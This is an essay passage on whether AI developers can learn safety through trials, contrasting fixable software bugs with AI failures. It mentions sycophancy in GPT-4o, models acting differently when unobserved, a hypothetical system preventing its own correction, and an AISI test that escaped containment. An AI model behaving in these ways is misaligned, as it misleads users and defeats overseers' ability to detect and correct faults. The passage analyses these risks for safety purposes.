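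OpenAI's 2025 argument assumed that each system would be safe enough to release and that the company would learn from it how to make the next one safe. The staff Mills describes think the latest systems may not be safe enough. If they are right, the company has to find the missing safety measures without releasing the model. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try.

### When repair has worked

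Users and engineers repaired seL4, libcrux and Lean repeatedly, and the circumstances were favourable each time. Someone noticed the fault and could demonstrate it with a crash, a wrong number or a proof of False. The maintainers could replace the faulty part, and the software did not resist the change. The harm in the meantime was small enough to accept, even though libcrux's wrong formula went unnoticed for 18 months and seL4's cache flaw was in every version of the kernel until 2026.

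Some AI failures are similar. The sycophantic GPT-4o behaved badly in front of millions of people, but OpenAI still had the old version ready. The company could also pause its long-running model after seeing what it had done. The case for learning from trials is strong for faults like these, because requiring complete certainty before any trial would have kept developers from learning useful things with only modest harm.

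Failures that a model shows only when it believes nobody is watching don't meet the first condition, because developers have nothing to demonstrate or repair. Other failures are easy to see but impossible to reverse. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall the copies if it later finds a fault. The extreme case would be a system that could stop people from correcting it.

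Whether a trial takes place before or after release greatly affects the harm it does, but the boundary is less secure for AI than for ordinary software. AISI meant to keep its test inside a controlled environment, and in that sense it was a trial before release, yet it reached a real developer. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. Two months after reporting the incident, it was able to resume most of its testing.

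So the institute improved its safeguards by trial and error too, and it could do so because the first serious failure caused no real-world harm. Developers who rely on trials to learn about a dangerous system need containment that already works, since the system may escape in the same trial that reveals a flaw in the containment.
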